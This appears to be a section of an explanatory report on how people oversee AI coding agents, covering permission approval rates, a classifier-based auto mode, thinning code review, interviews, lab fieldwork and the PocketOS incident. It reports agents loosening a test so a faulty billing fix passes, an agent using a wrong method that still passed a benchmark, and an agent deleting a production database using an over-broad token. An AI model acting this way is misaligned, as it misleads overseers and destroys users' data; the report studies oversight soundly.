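People sometimes interrupt an agent to add a detail they forgot or because they have changed their minds, so an interruption does not show that they found a fault. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop probably reflects a better agent at least in part, but interventions would also have fallen if staff had stopped checking the agent's work.

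Anthropic's interpretation is that as people gain experience, they stop approving each action and instead intervene at the right moments. The records support the first part. Testing the second would require knowing how often people intervened when they were needed.

### What a 97% approval rate means

People who still receive permission prompts approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported an approval rate of 93% in March 2026, and by August Anthropic put it at 97%. Users rejected only 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

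Because most commands are safe, the 97% approval rate alone can't show that many people click by reflex, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, an attentive user might refuse it and 29 safe ones as a matter of preference. An inattentive user might refuse 30 safe ones for the same reason and approve the dangerous one, and would also have a 97% approval rate.

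The contrast with plans is more informative, because it suggests that people push back when they can read a proposal as a whole while it is still easy to change. Some of those rejections will be requests for small changes, though, and people in the plan-editing experiment described earlier often trusted flawed plans and made good ones worse. A high rejection rate therefore shows that people engage with plans, but not that they judge them well.

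The approval rate also excludes requests that users have chosen not to review. As of June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Anthropic therefore commissioned a direct test. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not on what. They stopped the command 13.6% of the time overall, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is an experiment rather than a usage record, and testers in an artificial environment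 had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Even so, it makes inattention a much more believable explanation for the 97%.

Alongside the testers, Anthropic tested auto mode, which replaces most prompts with a classifier, a program that judges each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 89.0% of the same dangerous commands and let 116 through. In the published counts, the testers stopped six of those 116, so adding a person as a second check would have raised the share caught to 89.6%. The testers did better on the commands that the classifier blocked, stopping 15% of them, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise.

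These results don't include how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked in the same test, and a checker can always catch more unsafe commands by blocking more commands overall. Anthropic also published them to justify making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers, which it did on 14 August 2026. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

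Its evidence from real sessions is weaker. Among sessions that a safety system had flagged between May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have been more likely to choose manual approval. Because the comparison covers only flagged sessions, auto mode's percentage would also fall if the system flagged more harmless sessions in that mode, even with no reduction in harm.

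Auto mode adds an automated classifier between the agent and the person, so its users oversee a nested system even when they run a single agent. It would probably not help with the billing repair, because loosening a test is a small, reversible edit inside the project and the classifier checks for other kinds of damage. Manual approval would have shown the edit to a person, who on these figures would very likely have approved it.

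Outsiders cannot check most of these numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish measurements of how well people and systems oversee their agents' actions. The company also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data. This would help make such numbers more accurate, but verifying an approval rate would not make it less ambiguous.

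### More code and thinner review

Code review records are less closely tied to the vendors. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that a colleague can review before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

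The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the pull requests also became larger. By then, the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI, and the rest to changes that affected all developers at once, which may or may not have been due to AI.

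Review did not keep up. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests was also growing. For every 1,000 pull requests at the start of the period, there were 3,100 at the end. The number with no human reviewer rose from about 110 to about 990, a ninefold increase. People did more reviewing in total, and even the number of reviews with comments rose by about two-thirds, but the number of pull requests grew faster. The company filled the gap with automated reviewers, and late in the period it began to let some changes through on automated approval alone.

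AI-authored changes got at least as much attention as comparable human ones. He et al. compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, and found that the AI-authored ones were about as likely to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. They also took around 20% longer to merge after the first human review. The decline in review affected everyone's code, which is more consistent with a shortage of reviewers than with complacency about AI in particular.

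Public records show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined GitHub projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests that used AI and to 46% for those that didn't.

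Developers the paper calls "fleet operators" had the lowest review rates, with other people reviewing fewer than 30% of their pull requests. They are the closest example in these records to one person supervising many agents. But their review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so part of the gap reflects who they are and which projects they work on. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests made jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code got such pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

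### Whether reverts measure oversight

Despite the thinner review, He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project within two weeks of merging AI-authored code. The Anthropic employment study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not. It reports no difference between agent-written and human-written code in how often people later deleted or reverted it. Engineers chose when to adopt, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

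It may be partly true that the lost human review contributed little and that automated reviewers caught whatever people would have caught. Two companies with heavy AI use saw no surge in work that was later undone, and a collapse in quality would probably have caused one.

A revert requires someone to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change, and decide that undoing the change is better than repairing it. The revert rate depends on how many faults people find as well as how many exist, so it can stay the same while oversight weakens and more faults get through. Suppose 4% of changes are faulty and people notice and revert half of those, for a revert rate of 2%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8% and people notice and revert only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 2%, but faulty changes left in the product rise from 2% to 6% of all changes.

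Growth in the number of changes also hides faults. If a revert typically comes a month after the original change, April's reverts mostly concern March's changes, but the share is calculated from April's larger total. He and his colleagues acknowledge this problem, and add that counting reverts and quick fixes misses incidents, defects that take longer to appear, and code that becomes harder to maintain. They conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

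The billing repair would probably never count as a revert. The fault affects only some customers, and the loosened test no longer exposes it. When a customer complains weeks later, a programmer is more likely to correct the calculation than to undo the repair, because undoing it would bring back the double charge. The record would then show a successful change and a later, ordinary bug fix.

A better measure would count faults rather than corrections. Each month, a company could have experienced engineers thoroughly examine a random sample of merged changes without telling them which ones a human had reviewed. Comparing the fault rates of reviewed and unreviewed changes would show what review was still catching. This would take time that the company's reviewers evidently don't have, though 50 changes a month would be a small share of the total when each developer now produces tens of pull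 requests.

### Approval and understanding

Even a complete log would not show whether people understood what they approved. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) shows how wide the gap between approval and understanding can be. In a trial, 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis that involved choices with more than one reasonable answer. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time.

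Because the assignment was random, shared views between the agent and the analysts can't explain agreement that high. With two options and no influence from the agent, they would have matched about half the time. The 86% is not an error rate, because the options were defensible and following the agent was not necessarily a mistake. But a usage record would show each choice as a qualified person's decision, without any sign that a different random assignment would probably have changed it.

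More detailed logging could narrow the gap a little by recording whether a reviewer opened the changed test file and how long it stayed on the screen. An approval two seconds after a 400-line change appears is good evidence that nobody read it. A longer viewing time is much weaker evidence that someone did. If the log for the billing repair shows that someone had the test file open for 40 seconds and then approved the change, that person may have decided the looser test was acceptable, or may have spent the time on a different line.

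## Interviews, fieldwork and incident reports

A log can record that someone kept a test file open for 40 seconds before approving a change, but learning what that person was checking requires asking them. Interviews, fieldwork and incident reports can establish that a habit or fault exists and explain how it arises, but not how common it is. If one developer in ten has a particular habit, a random group of 17 has an 83% chance of including at least one of them. But if five of the 17 describe the habit, the share among all developers could plausibly be from 10% to 56%. The groups in these studies were not random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

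Most of the people in these interviews, field studies and incident reports instruct one agent or several separate ones, so applying their experience to an orchestrator with subagents is usually an extrapolation.

### Four kinds of oversight work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports on interviews that Shipi Dhanorkar, Samir Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu held in July and August 2025 with 17 developers, most of them very experienced. Twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, partly because confidentiality agreements made people at other firms reluctant to take part. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, so the study provides little evidence about overnight runs. The interviewer asked what they did before, during and after a run, and these questions partly shaped the four kinds of oversight in the results.

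Some oversight happens before the agent receives a task. Developers wrote instruction files, listed actions the agent must never take, and limited how much it could do without asking. One developer called the instruction file "the most important asset", while another mostly kept the default settings. Several still felt they had little real control. One worked with an agent set up by another team and had no say in which model it used. The person above an orchestrator can have similarly little control if a colleague or an optimiser wrote the standing instructions.

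Developers also planned jobs with the agent, splitting them into small pieces that they could test separately. They found it hard to judge how much to spell out. One gave the example of asking for a route from X to Y with a break at T. The agent would write that one stop into the code, but the developer wanted a setting for the length of the break. Similarly, "Fix the double charge" leaves unspecified what should happen for customers who move to a cheaper plan.

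The people interviewed rarely watched agents at work. A few noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. One found that correcting an agent partway through didn't get it back on track, and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. With an orchestrator, a restart could also discard the work of subagents that had made no errors.

Reviewing the finished work came up most often. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewers struggled because they hadn't written the code. One spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. Reviewers also had to reread everything after each correction, since the agent might have altered something else.

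### Passed tests as proof

To avoid reading everything, developers relied on shortcuts. They took a good plan as a sign of good work and passing tests as proof of correct code, and they assumed that skimming summaries or function names would reveal problems. When the code was unfamiliar, they trusted the agent. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, and said the lines "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when they agreed, though agreement is weak evidence if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

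Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because agents produce more than anyone can read. That is fair, but the interviews can't show how many faults people miss by taking them.

One developer agreed the test cases with the agent in advance, told it to run them, and then looked at the results instead of the code. In the billing case, this developer would see every test pass. The test that would have sent them to the repair subagent's code no longer fails, so they would have no reason to read that code. The plan wouldn't help either, because it would probably have been to find the function, repair it and get the tests passing, and the agents did all of that.

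Another developer proposed a stricter version, in which people take full responsibility for the tests and can then treat the code as a black box. For the billing repair, this would have worked only if no agent could edit the tests. Whether the shortcut is safe depends heavily on who can change the tests, which a developer who looks only at the results may not know.

### Watching less and checking later

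Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) offer a partly independent check in *The Work Behind Delegation*, since they recruited through university forums and developer communities in South Korea and through international networks. They watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects for about 40 minutes, then asked them to draw how they supervised. The researchers started from an older model of supervising machines that has a monitoring stage. They had to add a waiting stage because people left agents running and did something else, including one participant who would do other work or "just watch YouTube".

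Park and colleagues then studied 102 Reddit discussions about coding agents. In the first 30, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision, of which 33% concerned reviewing finished work and 7% concerned monitoring. These percentages measure what people write about, not how they spend their time, but they fit the Microsoft interviews.

Some of the Reddit users had built nested systems to supervise for them. One had agents watch for other agents that were stuck. Another had an "Advisor" agent send work back to an "Implementer" until it found nothing wrong. Others preferred hooks, ordinary software that runs automatically at set points, because an agent can ignore a written rule when its context fills up but "a hook is code". The preference makes sense, though nobody measured whether any of these arrangements caught more faults.

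Delays matter more when several agents run side by side. The developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed, half of them PhD interns at a Microsoft research organisation, most often missed errors and requests for clarification. Ten of the 14 arranged their screens so that they could see every session at a glance. Participants watched for a spinner or a blinking dot to stop, which shows whether an agent is still busy but not whether its work is right. One participant mostly read the agents' written notes, and said, "I'm not looking at code." Another had learned that when sessions overlapped in the same code, sorting out the results could take longer than doing the jobs in sequence.

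### The right number by the wrong method

Fieldwork lets researchers see the work itself instead of relying on what people remember and are willing to admit in interviews. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary lab tasks in a way scientists would accept.

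In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The lab's rule is to calculate an average for each fly and then average those results across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the benchmark marked it correct.

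Suppose five flies move at 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 millimetres a second. The group average is 12, which is also the speed of the third fly. In the next recording, the third fly might be the slowest, and its speed would then be below the average. To catch the fault, the team had to reconstruct what the agent had done, and someone had to know the lab's rule. Auditing caught it only because researchers whose job was to study the agent re-examined a result that had already passed.

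The lead researcher also showed Passi and Singh how to check a different task, in which an agent labels whether a fly's leg is on the ground or in the air at each moment as the fly walks. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their plotted positions should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, something went wrong before the labelling. The plot takes seconds to read, which makes it far more useful than a scrolling log.

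Someone checking the plot can still miss a serious error. Python numbers video frames from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between the two languages can shift every label by a frame while barely changing the plot. Passi and Singh present the plot as an example of real-time monitoring, but the team normally examined runs after they had finished. The example shows what a good cue looks like, but it doesn't show that someone could act on it in time.

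Steering means setting up and guiding an agent before it starts, and there was disagreement about how much of the method to put in the prompt. A sparse prompt left the agent to make its own assumptions, and the agent did slightly worse with one in a small experiment. A detailed prompt used more tokens and could "smuggle a solution" into what was meant to be a test of the agent. For someone with real work to do, giving away the solution isn't a problem, but the effort is, because writing down every step that matters may amount to doing much of the job.

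The laboratory cases involve single agents, but Passi and Singh also cite a study of Magentic-One, a nested system in which an orchestrator directs four specialists. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The answer was two city names, and reading the messages at 250 words a minute would take 29 minutes. Looking up the birthplaces would probably be quicker, but checking only the answer would not have caught the fly error, where the answer was acceptable and only the method was wrong.

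Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene usefully only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and have some control over it. In the systems they observed, builders had put more effort into pause buttons and approval prompts than into helping people understand what they were approving. They recommend letting users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. They also want organisations to arrange access to logs before anything goes wrong, and to give overseers the time and authority to stop a run. Otherwise, overseers may take the blame for failures they had no practical way to prevent.

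### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim, that overseeing agents damages the abilities it requires. Passi co-wrote their position paper, the interview study and the laboratory report, so agreement among the three is not independent confirmation.

They combine approval fatigue with Bainbridge's point that operators lose skills they no longer practise. They add that if a company trains its models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Those would make careless approval more likely.

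The paper's references come from very different kinds of research.

| Claim | Evidence about agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People stop reading what they approve | Anthropic's account of permission prompts, and an online guide with no named author | A 2013 study of boredom and distraction in people supervising several unmanned vehicles |
| People lose track of what the system is doing | Interviews with developers, a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post | A 1995 study of people who had to take over from automation |
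| Skills decline | Mostly developers' own impressions | Studies of doctors who used AI in colonoscopies, people who wrote essays with a chatbot, and students who relied on AI dialogue systems |
| Careless approval feeds back into training | An argument, without an observed case | Research in which users preferred chatbots that agreed with them |

The evidence for approval fatigue is fairly good, especially when combined with the earlier finding that paid testers stopped fewer dangerous commands after many prompts. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is much weaker. In the essay study, people who used a chatbot had lower brain connectivity, but that does not measure whether a programmer can still find a billing error after a year of supervising agents. The colonoscopy study is more relevant because it concerns professional skill, but a doctor who uses AI during an examination still performs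 the examination rather than supervising an agent that does it.

The distinction matters because the two problems call for different remedies. A rest or a change of task may relieve fatigue, while a person who has lost a skill needs practice. Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of measures, which cover both:

- adding friction at important moments, for example by having people write down their own view before they see the agent's
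- asking for fewer and more meaningful decisions, such as one review of a complete set of changes
- monitoring the quality of oversight, by planting known errors or checking whether reviews are getting shorter
- training people to judge AI output, and having them regularly do the job without AI
- scheduling breaks, and rotating people between tasks
- giving the review to someone competent who doesn't gain from approving the work

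Writing down the expected charge in advance would work well for the billing repair. If the person notes that the customer on the cheaper plan should owe 20 euros, and then runs that case on the finished code, the resulting charge of 35 euros will stand out. This takes about a minute.

A company could plant errors to measure what share of them its reviewers catch. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 70%, though with so few errors the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff. They also acknowledge early evidence that people like a system less when it discourages them from relying on it too much. They do not test any of their measures on people overseeing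 agents.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Their reply shows that the comparison is imperfect, but not that people fail to adapt. Some people are trying to adapt. One developer in the Reddit discussions periodically rewrote "one risky function or migration" without the agent, to keep a mental map of the code. Following overseers for a year or more would show whether habits like this are enough.

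### One session with four subagents

*The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) gives a rare first-hand account of supervising subagents. Rahul Garg, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, had four subagents restructuring part of a program in Claude Code. Their results came back out of order, and the session began to feel harder to follow than the code. Garg stopped because something felt off, though there had been no alert or error, and then asked the orchestrator to criticise its own decision to use four agents.

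The inquiry found a near miss. While other subagents were writing elsewhere in the project, one subagent ran a command that temporarily sets aside unfinished changes across all of it. Nothing broke, and the command would have been reasonable with a single agent. Nesting therefore did play a part here, though more exactly the problem was that several agents were changing one project at once.

Garg had been more worried about cost. Three of the subagents took about 12, 7 and 5.5 minutes, so running them in parallel saved roughly half the time. But when the orchestrator suggested checking on the others, and Garg agreed, it loaded a subagent's full transcript into its own context, adding tens of thousands of tokens. It did the same at a second check. The orchestrator judged that this cost more than all the work the subagents had duplicated. Although the transcripts and timings were real, Garg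 had no token counts for individual calls, so that ranking is the orchestrator's opinion of its own mistake.

Garg concluded that subagents are useful mainly because they keep clutter away from the orchestrator, and wrote four short rules into the project's standing instructions. The rules include using two to four agents at a time, merging tasks that need the same files, and not fetching a whole transcript to answer a simple question. The rules are sensible for the orchestrator, but the clutter they keep out could include a subagent's explanation that it loosened a test.

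In a later session, Garg found that subagents did not automatically receive the skills active in the main conversation. The first proposed fix was for the orchestrator to list its planned subagents and wait for approval each time. Garg dropped this idea, expecting to soon be approving the lists "on autopilot". Under the final rule, the orchestrator tells each subagent which skills to load and asks for approval only when it plans an unusually large group of subagents or when it is unclear which agent owns a file.

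*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a conceptual list of risks, calls hand-overs that a person can't follow "oversight illegibility" and an overwhelmed reviewer "oversight saturation". Garg had both difficulties, and the account shows that reducing one can worsen the other, since an approval step meant to make the hand-overs clearer would have created more to approve. This is one person's experience with one model, Claude Sonnet 5, and Garg does not present the thresholds as general rules.

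### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Incidents tend to reach the press when the damage is sudden and obvious. A customer who pays 35 euros instead of 20 is unlikely to make the news, so published cases are a poor guide to faults whose effects are small or hard to notice.

In the best-known case of 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, along with the backups stored with it, on 24 April. Aquino (2026) interviewed the founder, Jeremy Crane, for *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The deletion affected live data. The agent had access to a token with far wider permissions than the task needed.

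Crane was at the computer, watching, when an AI coding agent deleted a company database in nine seconds, about long enough to read 37 words at an ordinary speed. Crane realized something had happened only when text messages arrived saying that systems were going down. *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, published by Computing, reports a 30-hour outage. Crane wrote in a post on X that the agent, when asked to explain itself, listed the safety rules it had violated. Those rules had already been in its instructions. The explanation came too late to prevent the damage, and Passi and Singh caution that such after-the-fact accounts can be incomplete or wrong.

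Nothing in these accounts suggests that subagents were involved. A single agent had wide permissions and the hosting service, Railway, carried out its request immediately, which is enough to explain the deletion. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says the company treated the agent's request like any other authorised one. Another layer of agents could have made the deletion harder to see, but it already happened too fast for a person to stop.

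Railway's support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) describes a similar case. Another customer asked for any copy of a database from before the evening of 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. An employee replied that the company's 48-hour recovery period covered only deletions made by hand on its website, not requests sent by software. The thread doesn't mention an agent. Without a recovery period, any customer whose software sent the wrong request could lose data, whether or not AI was involved.

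Crane complained that there had been no confirmation step. One might have helped, since the owner of a live database has more reason to read a warning than a paid tester does, but it would have relied on Crane's attention at exactly the right moment. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full, and extended its 48-hour delay on deletions. With that delay in place, Crane would not have needed to catch the deletion as it happened, and could have read the text messages, worked out what was wrong and cancelled it with most of two days to spare.
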